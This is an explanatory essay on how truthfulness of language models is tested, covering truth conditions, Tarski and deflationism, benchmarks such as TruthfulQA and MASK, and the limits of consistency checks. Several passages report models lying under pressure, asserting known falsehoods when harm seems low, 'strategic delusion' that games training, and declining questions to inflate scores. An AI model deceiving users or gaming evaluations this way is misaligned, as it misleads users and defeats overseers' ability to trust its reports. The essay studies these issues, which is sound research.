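# Testing whether language models tell the truth: truth conditions and the limits of consistency

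## What a truthfulness test measures

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to produce text in reply to what a user types. Its answers read fluently whether or not they are correct. A truthfulness evaluation measures how often they are true. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, because someone writes down the right option beforehand and a script counts the matches. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no such answer key. The model replies with a paragraph containing different kinds of statements, and someone has to judge each one separately.

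Take a user who asks a model about the James Webb Space Telescope and gets this (invented) answer:

> The James Webb Space Telescope launched on 25 December 2021. It sits about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. It is the largest telescope in space, and it is the best investment NASA has made. It will still be working in 2040. I checked NASA's website for this.

The answer makes six claims, each a single assertion that someone can judge true or false. A claim's truth condition is what has to be the case for the claim to be true. The first claim is true if a rocket carrying the telescope left the ground on that date. NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope*, the agency's page on the mission, gives the same date and distance as the answer. The other claims are harder to judge. "The best investment" has no clear truth condition until someone says what makes an investment good. The 2040 claim has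 a clear enough condition, but nobody can check it yet. The last sentence is about what the model did, and NASA's page can't settle it because the page would be the same whether or not the model opened it.

### Truthfulness and honesty

In everyday speech "truthful" and "honest" are near synonyms. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, pulled them apart. A truthful system states only what is true, whatever it believes. An honest system states only what it believes. They added a third property, being undeluded, for a system that believes only what is true. With S standing for any statement:

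$$\text{Truthful: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

$$\text{Honest: } \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

$$\text{Undeluded: } \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

For "true" they took the minimal view, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

A system that is honest and undeluded is also truthful, because the second and third lines together imply the first. Honesty alone is not enough, since a model that has learned the wrong launch date and repeats it is honest but says something false. A model can also say something true dishonestly. Suppose it expects the telescope to fail by 2035 but writes "2040" because the user seems to hope for that, and 2040 turns out to be right.

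Evans and colleagues wanted standards for AI systems to target truthfulness first, mostly for practical reasons. To check honesty, an evaluator has to know what the system believes, and a developer who wanted a system free to lie could build one whose beliefs nobody can read. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges this difficulty, calling honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers can't tell what a model takes to be true. Also, if training rewards some falsehood and penalises dishonesty, a system can earn the reward and avoid the penalty by coming to believe the falsehood, which Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. A truthfulness check isn't vulnerable to this because it compares the statement with the world, whatever the system believes.

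Some researchers test honesty anyway, by inferring belief from behaviour. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) started from propositions with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. They gave the model a prompt that pressured it to state a falsehood, then asked about the same proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they added two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief; if not, they recorded "no belief". They classified a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted the belief, and the belief itself as inaccurate if it contradicted the known answer.

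Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). None of the leading models of early 2025 in Ren and colleagues' main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The test uses consistency only as a sign of what the model believes. To find out whether the belief is correct, Ren and colleagues had to compare it with an answer from outside the model.

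Developers now also report honesty and factual accuracy separately. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (the document of test results that accompanies a release), Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be low. On factual questions it had to answer without looking anything up, it declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

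Under some conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define an honest answer as the one the system finds most probable given what it observes. They prove that, in suitable environments, the honest ways of answering are exactly the truthful ones if the system observes enough to single out the true answer and is capable enough to draw the right conclusion. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen. If the linesmen make a mistake, even a perfectly competent referee who trusts them makes an honest wrong call, because he lacks the right information. If the linesmen are right but the referee has convinced himself that someone bribed them, his call is still honest but wrong, this time because he reasoned badly. The proof also assumes that the system and its questioners describe the world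 with the same set of variables, and that the system is never wrong about what it directly observes.

A good model plausibly meets both requirements for the launch date, but no model, however capable, meets both for the 2040 claim, because nothing anyone can observe today settles it. The theorem also doesn't give developers a method for producing honesty. The impossibility in the title is that training that selects only on behaviour, and doesn't favour any one of several equally capable systems, may produce one that gives whatever answer its evaluator would accept, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

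### Literal truth and the refusal problem

An evaluator who chooses to test truthfulness must still decide how strict to be. The best-known early answer is *TruthfulQA*, a benchmark, or fixed set of questions with a scoring method. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions to draw out falsehoods that models learn from people, such as the belief that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck. They counted a claim as true only if it "describes the literal truth about the real world", so a claim that holds only inside a tradition, such as that Libras have friendly personalities, counts as false. They compare this standard to that of a scientific article or Wikipedia.

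Lin and colleagues then defined a truthful answer as one that avoids asserting a false statement. By that definition, a model that answered "I have no comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful, so they scored informativeness separately. Human evaluators gave each answer one of thirteen labels, each with a fixed truth score. Declining to comment on an answerable question scores 1.0 for truth and 0.1 for informativeness. A subjective statement scores 0.5 for truth and a self-contradictory one 0.49.

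The pass mark is 0.5, so the last two numbers mean that the subjective answer just passes and the contradictory one just fails. "The best investment NASA has made" would therefore probably count as truthful under this scheme, although no one has found it to be true. A pass means only that the evaluators did not find the answer false.

The refusal problem shows up in the results. The best model of 2021 was a version of GPT-3 with a prompt telling it to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. It was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%, so nearly two thirds of its truthful answers gave the user little or no information. The human participant was truthful on 94% of questions and both truthful and informative on 87%.

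These figures are out of date as measurements of models. In 2021 the largest models generally did worst, but *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, a January 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, found that this trend had reversed. It also found that the strongest model tested was probably close to human level on a new version of the benchmark, in which the model chooses between one true and one false answer. The update stresses that the questions cover only a narrow part of truthfulness.

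That two-choice version also has a flaw, because an answer's style can help identify whether it is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that is not given the question and uses only six features of style, including length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. It picks out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% by chance. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. A good score on this version is therefore not by itself good evidence that a model can identify true answers by their content. Removing the pairs with the strongest style cues left 476 of 790, and the classifier's accuracy on those fell to 52.2%.

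Newer benchmarks handle refusals in other ways, and each creates its own incentive. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) sorts answers into correct, incorrect, not attempted and unknown, which means the grader can't tell whether the answer matches the key. Scoring the share of all questions answered correctly encourages guessing, because a wrong guess scores the same as a refusal. If only attempted questions count, a model can raise its score by declining those it is likely to get wrong. GPT-5 left 13.3% of questions unattempted and got 64.3% of the rest right. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) scores open-ended answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. An answer scores 1 for meeting a criterion, 0 for omitting it and a negative number for contradicting it, so a cautious answer ranks above a confidently wrong one. How much worse a falsehood is than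 an omission depends on what the answer is for, and the benchmark's designers have to choose the size of the penalty.

### From prompt to score

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual three-step procedure for checking long answers: split the output into individual facts, verify each one against outside knowledge, and combine the results. Here is the full procedure for the telescope answer, in a little more detail.

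1. An evaluator writes the prompt, here a request for information about the telescope.
2. The model produces its answer.
3. A person or a program splits the answer into claims, in this case six.
4. The evaluator states a truth condition for each claim.
5. The evaluator gathers evidence that bears on the condition, such as NASA's mission page for the launch date.
6. A person, or a judge model (a language model that decides whether an answer or claim is correct), compares the evidence with the condition and reaches a verdict.
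7. A formula turns the verdicts into a score.

Many benchmarks do most of steps 4 to 6 in advance by storing a reference answer for each question, then compare the model's answer with it. This works for a fact like the launch date, but works badly for a paragraph that could have made many different claims.

Decisions at every step affect the final score. Suppose the evaluator judges three of the six telescope claims true and one false, and can't reach a verdict on the other two. The answer scores 50% if the formula counts all six claims and 75% if it counts only those with a verdict. Both scores are correct, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which claims were counted.

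An evaluation's ground truth is the set of verdicts it treats as correct, together with the process that produced them. Evans and colleagues suggest that this process could be a panel of experts, something decentralised like Wikipedia or a prediction market, or a set of AI systems, and they expect any of these to make errors. Lin and colleagues tested their own benchmark by showing an outside checker 100 of its questions, each with one true and one false answer. The checker disagreed with them on 7%. Allowing for the checker's own mistakes, they estimated that people who read the instructions would dispute 2 to 6% of their evaluations. A two-point gap between models could therefore come entirely from the evaluators' judgments.

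Steps 4 to 6 also take the most work. As *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out, checking claims against evidence works only where suitable reference material exists, which excludes most open-ended advice, reasoning and forecasting. This explains much of the appeal of methods that don't use evidence. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) calls these methods "reference-free" and includes those that sample several answers and compare them. An internal check is any test of consistency or agreement that uses only model outputs.

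A model is consistent if its claims don't contradict one another and the probabilities it states don't conflict. The six telescope claims are consistent, and they would still be consistent if the first gave the launch year as 2019. A model that put the chance of the telescope working in 2040 at 70% and the chance of it not working then at 50% would be inconsistent, and an evaluator could see this without knowing anything about telescopes.

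Agreement is the share of repeated samples, or of different models, that give the same answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) calls agreement across repeated samples "self-consistency" and records it separately from accuracy. The separation matters because agreement can be computed from the answers alone, without the answer key needed to measure accuracy.

Internal checks therefore skip from step 2 or 3 to step 7. They score answers without a truth condition, evidence or a verdict on any claim. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* says that "a model that is consistently wrong is invisible to them". If an evaluator asks for the launch date twenty times and eighteen of the replies give the same date, agreement is 90% whether that date is 25 December 2021 or 24 December.

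## Disquotational and substantive truth conditions

In step 4 of the procedure above, the evaluator states a truth condition for each claim. The evaluator can do this with no effort by putting the claim in quotation marks, adding "is true if and only if", and repeating the claim without the marks. For example, "The James Webb Space Telescope is the largest telescope in space" is true if and only if the James Webb Space Telescope is the largest telescope in space. A short script could do this for every claim a model makes, and apart from a few paradoxical sentences, every condition it printed would be correct.

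This is a disquotational truth condition. A substantive truth condition states what the world must be like for the claim to be true, in terms that someone can check without already knowing whether it is true. The two are nearly the same for Webb's launch date, since the claim already includes a day and an event that anyone can look up, but they differ greatly for "the largest telescope in space".

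### Tarski's schema

The disquotational form comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, wanted to keep Aristotle's idea that a true statement describes things as they are, but he found the usual formulas, such as "agreement with reality", too vague to work with. He began with one example: "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Generalised, it becomes a schema:

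$$\text{(T)}\quad X \text{ is true if and only if } p$$

Here p stands for any sentence of the language and X for a name of that sentence. The simplest way to name a sentence is to put it in quotation marks, though Tarski pointed out that a name could also list the sentence's letters by their positions in the alphabet. The left side is about a sentence, while the right side is about snow.

Tarski treated each instance of the schema as a partial definition that fixes truth for one sentence, and he required a full definition to imply every instance. A language can have infinitely many sentences, so nobody can list all the instances. Tarski instead started with simple expressions that contain a variable, such as "x is white", and specified which objects satisfy them. He then added rules for compounds. For example, an object satisfies "x is white or x is cold" if it satisfies either half. A finite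 set of such rules settles the truth condition of every sentence.

Any two definitions that meet Tarski's requirement apply "true" to the same sentences. So if two evaluators accept the schema but give a sentence different verdicts, the cause is that they disagree about the facts or understand the sentence differently, not that they define truth differently.

Tarski also separated the language under discussion from the language used to discuss it. He did this because a language that can call its own sentences true runs into the liar paradox, in which a sentence that denies its own truth is true if and only if it isn't. The language used for the discussion has to contain every sentence of the language under discussion, or a translation of it. In an example from Raatikainen's *Truth and Theories of Truth*, "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white. Writing the part after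 "if and only if" requires knowing how to translate "Schnee".

Tarski did not intend his definition as a way of finding out what is true. He wrote that it implies nothing about when anyone may assert "snow is white", only that whoever asserts this sentence must be ready to assert that it is true. He also accepted that the definition supplies no general test for truth, and thought one can prove, in a certain sense, that nobody will ever find one.

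People often test a model by asking it "Is that true?" If a model has just given 2019 as Webb's launch year and then answers yes, its two answers comply with the schema, but the second gives the user no new information.

### What disquotation is good for

Deflationists hold that "it is true that snow is white" amounts to "snow is white", but they still think the word "true" is useful for a logical purpose, and only for that. On their view, some version of the schema captures everything significant about truth, and truth has no underlying nature for philosophers to discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997, revised 2026), Tarski's work inspired deflationists, although he was not one himself.

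W. V. O. Quine gave the first fully developed version in 1970. By calling the sentence "snow is white" true, he wrote, "we call snow white". The word becomes indispensable when a speaker can't repeat the sentences in question, or doesn't want to. Suppose a user has listened to an astronomer's lecture and wants to endorse all of it. Without the word "true", the user would need something like this:

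$$\forall p\,(\text{she said that } p \Rightarrow p)$$

Without the word "true", ordinary English cannot express this, because the last p stands where a whole sentence has to go, and a pronoun such as "it" can only replace a noun. "Everything she said is true" replaces an endless list: if she said that Webb launched in 2021, then Webb launched in 2021; if she said that Hubble has failed, then Hubble has failed; and so on. We cannot write even such a list for Tarski's example, "The first sentence written by Plato is true". Nobody can drop the word "true" from it, because nobody knows which sentence Plato wrote first.

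Later deflationists disagree about what "true" applies to. Paul Horwich, who published a book-length defence in 1990, applies it to propositions, which sentences in any language can express. Hartry Field, in a 1994 paper, applies it to sentences as the speaker understands them. Bar-On and Simmons, in *Deflationism*, worry that this is too narrow. Suppose someone who speaks no Russian has heard that Dmitri is always right, and says "What Dmitri says is true". She seems to understand her own remark, but on the strict disquotational account she doesn't, because she doesn't understand what Dmitri says.

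Evaluations depend on this generalising use. A truthful system was defined in the last section as one that states only what is true. That definition covers every statement the system might make, and so does a score such as "83% of the model's claims are true". A deflationist can accept both unchanged, as shorthand for long lists of statements about telescopes, poverty rates and broken mirrors.

Critics think that truth also has an explanatory role. People with true beliefs tend to get what they want, and the truth of their beliefs seems to be part of the reason. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Mary wants to go to a party and believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue. If her belief is true, she will probably get there, but if the party is at 1001 Southside Avenue, she probably won't. Deflationists answer that the explanation doesn't need the word "true". Mary gets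 there because the party is at 1001 Northside Avenue and she believes that it is.

Philip Kitcher argues that this misses something when many beliefs come from one source, such as a map, because truth then explains a whole pattern of successes. His argument is somewhat persuasive here, since a chatbot is more like a map than like a single belief about an address. But it makes little difference to a test who is right, because someone has to find out where the party is either way.

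### What a list of instances leaves out

More than twenty years before his deflationist paper, Field (1972) raised what became a classic objection to Tarski. In *Tarski's Theory of Truth*, he agreed that Tarski had shown how a sentence's truth depends on what its parts refer to. A simple sentence is true if its name refers to something that its predicate applies to. But Tarski defined reference itself with a list, in which "Deutschland" denotes Germany, "Frankreich" denotes France, and so on.

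Field compared this to valence, a number that chemists assign to each element and use to work out which elements combine and in what proportions. A chemist in the late nineteenth century could have defined valence by listing the number for each element, such as +1 for potassium and −2 for sulphur. The list would have been correct, but it wouldn't have explained why potassium has the valence it has. Chemists kept looking for an explanation, and early in the twentieth century they found it in the structure of atoms. Field added that if a list were good enough, one could make witchcraft compatible with physics by listing every witch with her victims.

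He thought the causal theories of reference that Saul Kripke and others were then developing might explain "denotes" the way atomic structure had explained valence. On these theories, "Cicero" refers to Cicero because speakers have passed the name down from people who had some contact with him. "Muon" refers to muons because muons caused the evidence physicists had for them, and everyone else picked up the word from physicists.

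A benchmark's answer key is a list of the kind Field had in mind. An evaluator with only the key has to add a line for each claim that nobody anticipated, just as a chemist with only a list has to add one for each new element. Evaluators can usually ignore Field's deeper question about what makes a word refer to a thing. They don't need to know why "Webb" refers to Webb unless they have some reason to doubt that it does.

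In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson (1967) took truth for granted and used Tarski's sentences to give meanings, whereas Tarski had taken meanings for granted and used the same sentences to define truth. Davidson's reason was that giving a sentence's truth conditions is one way of giving its meaning. He acknowledged that a single instance offers little, writing that the theory does not make the conditions "any clearer than the sentence itself does". He was interested in the system, particularly in how a word like "snow" makes the same contribution to every sentence in which it appears.

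Davidson also saw that a condition can be correct and still look like the wrong one. "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, because both halves are true. An evaluator could likewise pair "Webb launched on 25 December 2021" with "Paris is in France". This condition is easy to check, but it gives the right verdict only by luck, since it would give the same verdict if the launch had been delayed until January.

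Davidson tolerated such pairings if they followed from a theory that worked for every sentence of the language. But when the truth of a sentence is still in doubt, he wanted it paired with one that we have good reason to believe equivalent. A substantive truth condition has to meet this second requirement, so the evaluator needs grounds for thinking that the claim and the condition are either both true or both false before she knows which.

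It is hard to be a deflationist and also follow Davidson. If the schema explains what "true" means, and truth conditions explain what sentences mean, the explanation is circular. Bar-On and Simmons add that deflationists can't ignore meaning. "Worms wriggle" is true if worms wriggle only given that "Worms wriggle" means that worms wriggle. If the same words had meant something about crickets, their truth would not have depended on what worms do. A verdict therefore depends on both what the sentence means and how the world is, and an evaluator can be wrong about either.

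### Kölbel's two concepts

The debate over deflationism may have lasted so long because the two sides have different concepts of truth in mind. *"True" as Ambiguous* (Kölbel, 2007) argues that the word "true" expresses a deflationary concept on some occasions and a substantial one on others. In the deflationary sense, anything a person can think or say is a candidate for truth. If Kripke says that porridge tastes great, and porridge does taste great, what he says is true. In the substantial sense, a true claim represents objective reality correctly, so a remark about the taste of porridge may be neither true nor false. Kölbel treats substantial truths as, roughly, the deflationary truths that concern objective matters.

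An evaluator who agrees that Webb is the best investment NASA has made has to call that claim true in the deflationary sense, or she contradicts herself. She can still deny that it can be true or false in the substantive sense. If her benchmark uses only the deflationary sense, it will record her opinions as facts. TruthfulQA's separate label for subjective statements is one way to distinguish them.

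Kölbel's proposal can be challenged in several ways. For example, Heck argues that the ordinary word "true" is not a disquotational predicate, and that it isn't clear anyone could introduce one. The designers of an evaluation don't need to settle this, as long as they state which claims they treat as eligible to be judged true or false.

Kölbel's distinction has a similar name but concerns the concept of truth, whereas the distinction between disquotational and substantive truth conditions concerns how fully someone has spelled out a particular claim. Even a clearly objective claim, such as "Webb launched on 25 December 2021", has a disquotational condition, as every claim does.

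### What the schema cannot do for an evaluator

Suppose a model writes that Webb orbits L2, and an evaluator has to reach a verdict.

1. "Webb orbits L2" is true if and only if Webb orbits L2. This is correct.
2. To use the condition, she has to understand its right-hand side, which is the claim itself. If she has never heard of L2, she is no better off than before.
3. She also has to be able to find out whether the right-hand side holds. Understanding isn't enough for this: she understands "It will still be working in 2040" perfectly well and can't find out.
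4. If she lacks the understanding or the means of finding out, the condition doesn't supply it. If she has both, she could have checked the claim without writing the condition down.

So the disquotational condition never takes an evaluation from step 4 to step 5, where evidence gathering begins. A substantive condition can, because it describes where L2 is. She could check "Webb circles a point about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, directly opposite the Sun" against tracking data even if she had never seen the term "L2".

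A deflationist can agree with all of this but question what it has to do with truth, since the evaluator's problem was that she didn't know enough astronomy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the view, Venezuela's political history makes it true that Caracas is its capital, the physics of the solar system makes it true that the Earth revolves around the Sun, and the two truths have nothing else in common. A richer theory of truth wouldn't help the evaluator either. She could adopt the correspondence theory, on which a true claim agrees with reality, or the coherence theory, on which it fits into a larger system of claims, and she still wouldn't know where Webb is. Raatikainen similarly distinguishes defining truth from finding out which claims are true.

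I think this reply is right, and it means that people who design benchmarks don't have to choose a theory of truth. The substantive condition for the L2 claim is about a spacecraft and doesn't contain the word "true".

But the reply works only if the evaluator knows which question about telescopes to ask, and ordinary sentences often don't settle this. Field's example is "John takes grass", which one speaker might use to mean that John Smith smokes marijuana and another to mean that John Jones steals lawn material. The schema holds on either reading, as long as the quoted and unquoted sentences are read the same way. The evaluator can't work out which reading to test by learning more about grass.

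So someone has to decide how to read the claim and set a standard, such as how far from 1.5 million kilometres a distance can be and still count as "about" that. They also have to decide what evidence is enough, for example whether the agency's own page is sufficient or independent tracking is needed. Knowledge about telescopes helps with all of these decisions, but two well-informed people can still make them differently.

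This account is consistent with Field's guess that people developed a notion of truth to help them learn about the world from what others say. Suppose a friend comes back from Alabama and reports a foot of snow on the ground. The listener thinks the friend can recognize snow and has no reason to lie, so he concludes that the report is probably true, and therefore that there was snow in Alabama. The last step works only if the listener knows what the report describes. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer reasons in the same way, but usually knows much less about the speaker.

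### "The largest telescope in space"

The telescope answer in the last section included the claim that Webb is the largest telescope in space. Webb's main mirror is 6.5 metres across, and Hubble's is 2.4 metres. Spektr-R, a Russian radio telescope launched in July 2011, had a dish 10 metres across. The telescope stopped responding to commands in January 2019, and Russia ended the mission that May. Webb launched in December 2021, so the two never worked at the same time.

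| What "largest telescope in space" might mean | Comparison | Verdict on Webb |
|---|---|---|
| Widest mirror or dish on any telescope now working in space | Webb 6.5 m, Hubble 2.4 m | True |
| Widest mirror on any optical or infrared telescope ever launched | Webb 6.5 m, Herschel (a European infrared telescope) 3.5 m | True |
| Widest mirror or dish on any telescope ever launched | Spektr-R 10 m, Webb 6.5 m | False |
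| Widest mirror or dish on any telescope now in space, working or not | Spektr-R 10 m, Webb 6.5 m | False, if Spektr-R is still in orbit |
| Widest mirror or dish on any telescope working in space in mid-2018 | Spektr-R 10 m, Webb still on the ground | False |
| Heaviest telescope now in space | Hubble about 11 tonnes, Webb about 6 tonnes | False |

Spektr-R is a radio telescope that no longer works, so it overturns today's verdict only if the evaluator counts both radio dishes and defunct spacecraft. Counting just one of these makes no difference. The evaluator must also decide what counts as a telescope. NISAR, a radar satellite that NASA and India launched in 2025, has a 12-metre reflector, but it points at the ground and hardly anyone would call it a telescope.

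The readings also require different evidence. A list of operating observatories is enough to check the first row of the table. For the fourth, the evaluator would have to consult a satellite-tracking catalogue to find out whether a dead spacecraft is still in space. A press release that calls Webb "the largest telescope in space" wouldn't show whether any of the readings is true, because it has the same ambiguity as the claim.

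Most people who ask about Webb probably mean working telescopes, and on that reading the claim is true. A reasonable substantive condition would be "Of all the instruments working in space today that were built to observe the sky, Webb has the widest main mirror or dish." Another evaluator might mark the claim false because a careful answer would have included "optical". I would side with the evaluator who marks it true, but the other isn't making a mistake about telescopes. We can't use the disquotational condition to decide between them, because it is equally correct in every row of the table.

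An agreement check can also go wrong here. If one model names Webb as the largest and another names Spektr-R, the check records a conflict, although both answers may be correct under different readings of the question.

### Whether a model's sentences can be disquoted

So far the evaluator has treated the model's sentence as a sentence of her own language. Tarski required the right-hand side of the biconditional to be the same sentence as the one in quotation marks, or a translation of it. If the model's words don't refer to anything, removing the quotation marks replaces a meaningless sentence with a meaningful one, and the evaluator judges a sentence she supplied herself. Field's question about what ties words to things therefore matters in practice.

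Sceptics doubt that a model trained only on text can refer to a telescope, since it has never seen one and has only learned which words tend to occur near which others. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer them with the causal theories that Field had welcomed. Most people who use the name "Peano" have never met the mathematician, know little about him and have some false beliefs about him. They still refer to him, because their use of the name goes back through other speakers to the man himself. Ants that happened to trace the same letters in the sand would not refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen think that models may be more like the people than the ants, since they learn from words with a history of use. They are cautious about this conclusion, partly because referring may also require an intention to use words as the community does, and it isn't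 clear whether models have that intention.

Baggio and Murphy replied in the same year that the argument holds for a narrow class of expressions, most clearly proper names, and that it would be a mistake to generalise from these to reference in models as a whole. Their reply matters for the telescope claim because a causal chain links the name "Webb" to its bearer, but "largest" has no comparable bearer.

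Cappelen and Dever go further than Mandelkern and Linzen. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they argue that philosophers built their theories of reference around human speakers, but that these theories apply to AI systems once their specifically human features are removed. What a credit-scoring program's output is about would then depend largely on the program's history and surroundings, and looking inside the program might not reveal it. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), they defend the much stronger view that systems like ChatGPT are full linguistic agents with beliefs and intentions. Many philosophers reject this view, but the argument about reference doesn't depend on it.

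Philosophers separately dispute whether models assert anything. If they don't, then strictly speaking their answers contain no claims. In a tradition going back to Gottlob Frege, to assert something is to present it as true. Bar-On and Simmons distinguish this from presenting it as, for example, a conjecture or a remote possibility. In *AI Assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn require that a system's outputs have the function of describing how things are and that the people it deals with be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with rules. A model that has learned only to continue text fails the first requirement. One that developers have trained further to give correct answers may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still fails the second. In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) take such objections seriously but don't think they justify denying that a chatbot's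 output is assertion of any kind. They propose an intermediate category, proto-assertion, based on how children come to assert things.

These disputes matter less for a truthfulness evaluation than one might expect. A railway timetable asserts nothing by Butlin and Viebahn's standard, but a passenger can still find that it gives the wrong time for a train. In his 1994 account, Field proposed as a heuristic that when a person calls a sentence true, she means true as she understands it. This suggests that an evaluator can judge a model's sentence as its user would ordinarily understand it, since the user will act on that understanding. The evaluator still has to say what that understanding is, and so has to choose a reading.

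The rule doesn't apply to tests of honesty, which depend on what the model itself takes the sentence to mean. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how probable statements are instead of pursuing goals. Its designers need its statements to mean what users think they mean, much as Friedl and colleagues' proof relied on a shared set of variables.

Whether the model is asserting a sentence does affect which sentences belong in the test. A model writing a short story may have a character say that Webb launched in 2019, and a model helping a student may write "Suppose that Webb launched in 2019". The words and their disquotational truth condition are the same as in a factual error, but an evaluator who counted either sentence as a falsehood would misread the answer. She therefore has to check what the user asked for and read the surrounding sentences before splitting the answer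 into claims.

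## What a consistency check can prove

A consistency check can prove that a model has made a mistake. If a model gives 2021 as the Webb telescope's launch year in one reply and 2019 in another, an evaluator can tell without looking up the date that at least one is wrong. If the model gives the same year both times, she learns much less, since both replies may be right or both may be wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, built a testing method on this asymmetry. They wanted to test models on questions that nobody can yet answer, so they looked for groups of questions whose correct answers must stand in some relation, whatever those answers turn out to be. For example, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. With x for the questions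 and y for the correct answers, each such rule has the form:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \Rightarrow Q(y_1, y_2, \ldots)$$

In the example, P is the relation "the first event requires the second" and Q is "the second probability is at least as high as the first". If P holds for the questions but Q fails for the model's answers, at least one answer is wrong, but the check doesn't identify which. If Q holds, the answers may or may not be correct, because wrong answers can also satisfy Q. Fluri and colleagues compare this to looking for bugs in software, where "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs".

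Inconsistent answers prove a mistake only if the questions are related in the way the check assumes, so someone has to understand the questions well enough to confirm that. Fluri and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase questions and checked the results by hand, but they acknowledge that they may have missed some that describe a slightly different event. The same problem arises when two answers use "largest telescope" in different senses.

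A check can also miss a contradiction by comparing too few claims at once. *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves* (Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman, 2024) gives the example of "the earth is flat", "the earth has a blue sky" and "flat planets have red skies". Any two of these could be true together, but not all three, so a program that compares claims only in pairs may find nothing wrong.

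### Counting the consistent answers

Suppose an evaluator asks a model five unrelated yes-or-no questions and then asks the negation of each. The model gives ten answers, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. A consistent model answers each question and its negation differently, which leaves 2⁵ = 32 patterns. Only one of those 32 patterns is entirely true, and another is entirely false.

The check has eliminated 97% of the patterns, but the average number of correct answers per pattern is still five out of ten. A model that contradicts itself on a question gets exactly one of its two answers right, while a model that is consistent gets either both right or both wrong. A consistent model can therefore get zero out of ten, which is worse than the five a model gets by saying yes to everything.

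Adding questions makes the true pattern of answers a smaller share of the consistent ones, since n unrelated questions have 2ⁿ consistent patterns. Related questions have fewer. If Webb launched before 2020, it also launched before 2022, so these two questions have three consistent patterns instead of four. But logic alone can't reduce the number to one unless the claims are logical truths, and claims about a telescope's launch date aren't.

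Counting patterns treats them all as equally likely, which underestimates a model that is usually right. If a model answers a question and its negation, and each answer independently has a 70% chance of being right, then both are right with probability 0.49 and both are wrong with probability 0.09. The answers are consistent in either case, so a consistent pair is right about 84% of the time (0.49/0.58). This improvement depends on assuming that the model is usually right and that its errors are independent, and the consistency check tests neither assumption.

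### When the answers are probabilities

Suppose that a model gives a claim A a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.6. Exactly one of the two is true, so the ideal probabilities are 1 and 0 in some order, and they add up to 1. The model's probabilities add up to 1.4, so its absolute errors must total at least 0.4. The actual total is 0.8 if A is true and 1.2 if A is false. Someone who accepted the model's probabilities as fair prices would pay $1.40 for two tickets, one worth $1 if A is true and one worth $1 if A is false, and would lose 40 cents either way.

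A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. The nearest coherent pair to (0.8, 0.6) is (0.6, 0.4). The table compares these two pairs with another coherent pair, in which A has a probability near 0. Each score is the sum of the squared errors on A and not-A, so lower is better.

| Probabilities of A and not-A | Coherent? | Score if A is true | Score if A is false |
|---|---|---|---|
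| 0.8 and 0.6 | No | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | Yes | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | Yes | 1.96 | 0.0002 |

The second row beats the first whether or not A is true, so an evaluator can be sure the repair helps before anyone knows the answer. But if A is true, the incoherent model does far better than the coherent model in the third row.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the general result for squared error. As *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains, he distinguished two senses of coherence, one about avoiding sure losses on bets and one about not being beaten on squared error by a rival forecast in every possible outcome. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, extended the result to all continuous "proper" scoring rules, which are rules under which a forecaster expects the best score by stating the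 probability she really believes. For any finite list of events, they proved that:

1. every incoherent forecast has some coherent rival that scores better however things turn out;
2. no coherent forecast has a rival that scores at least as well however things turn out.

Absolute error isn't a proper scoring rule, because someone who believes an event is 60% likely can improve her expected score by announcing 65%. The result also fails for absolute error. Moving from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4) doesn't change the total error, which is 0.8 if the event happens and 1.2 if it doesn't.

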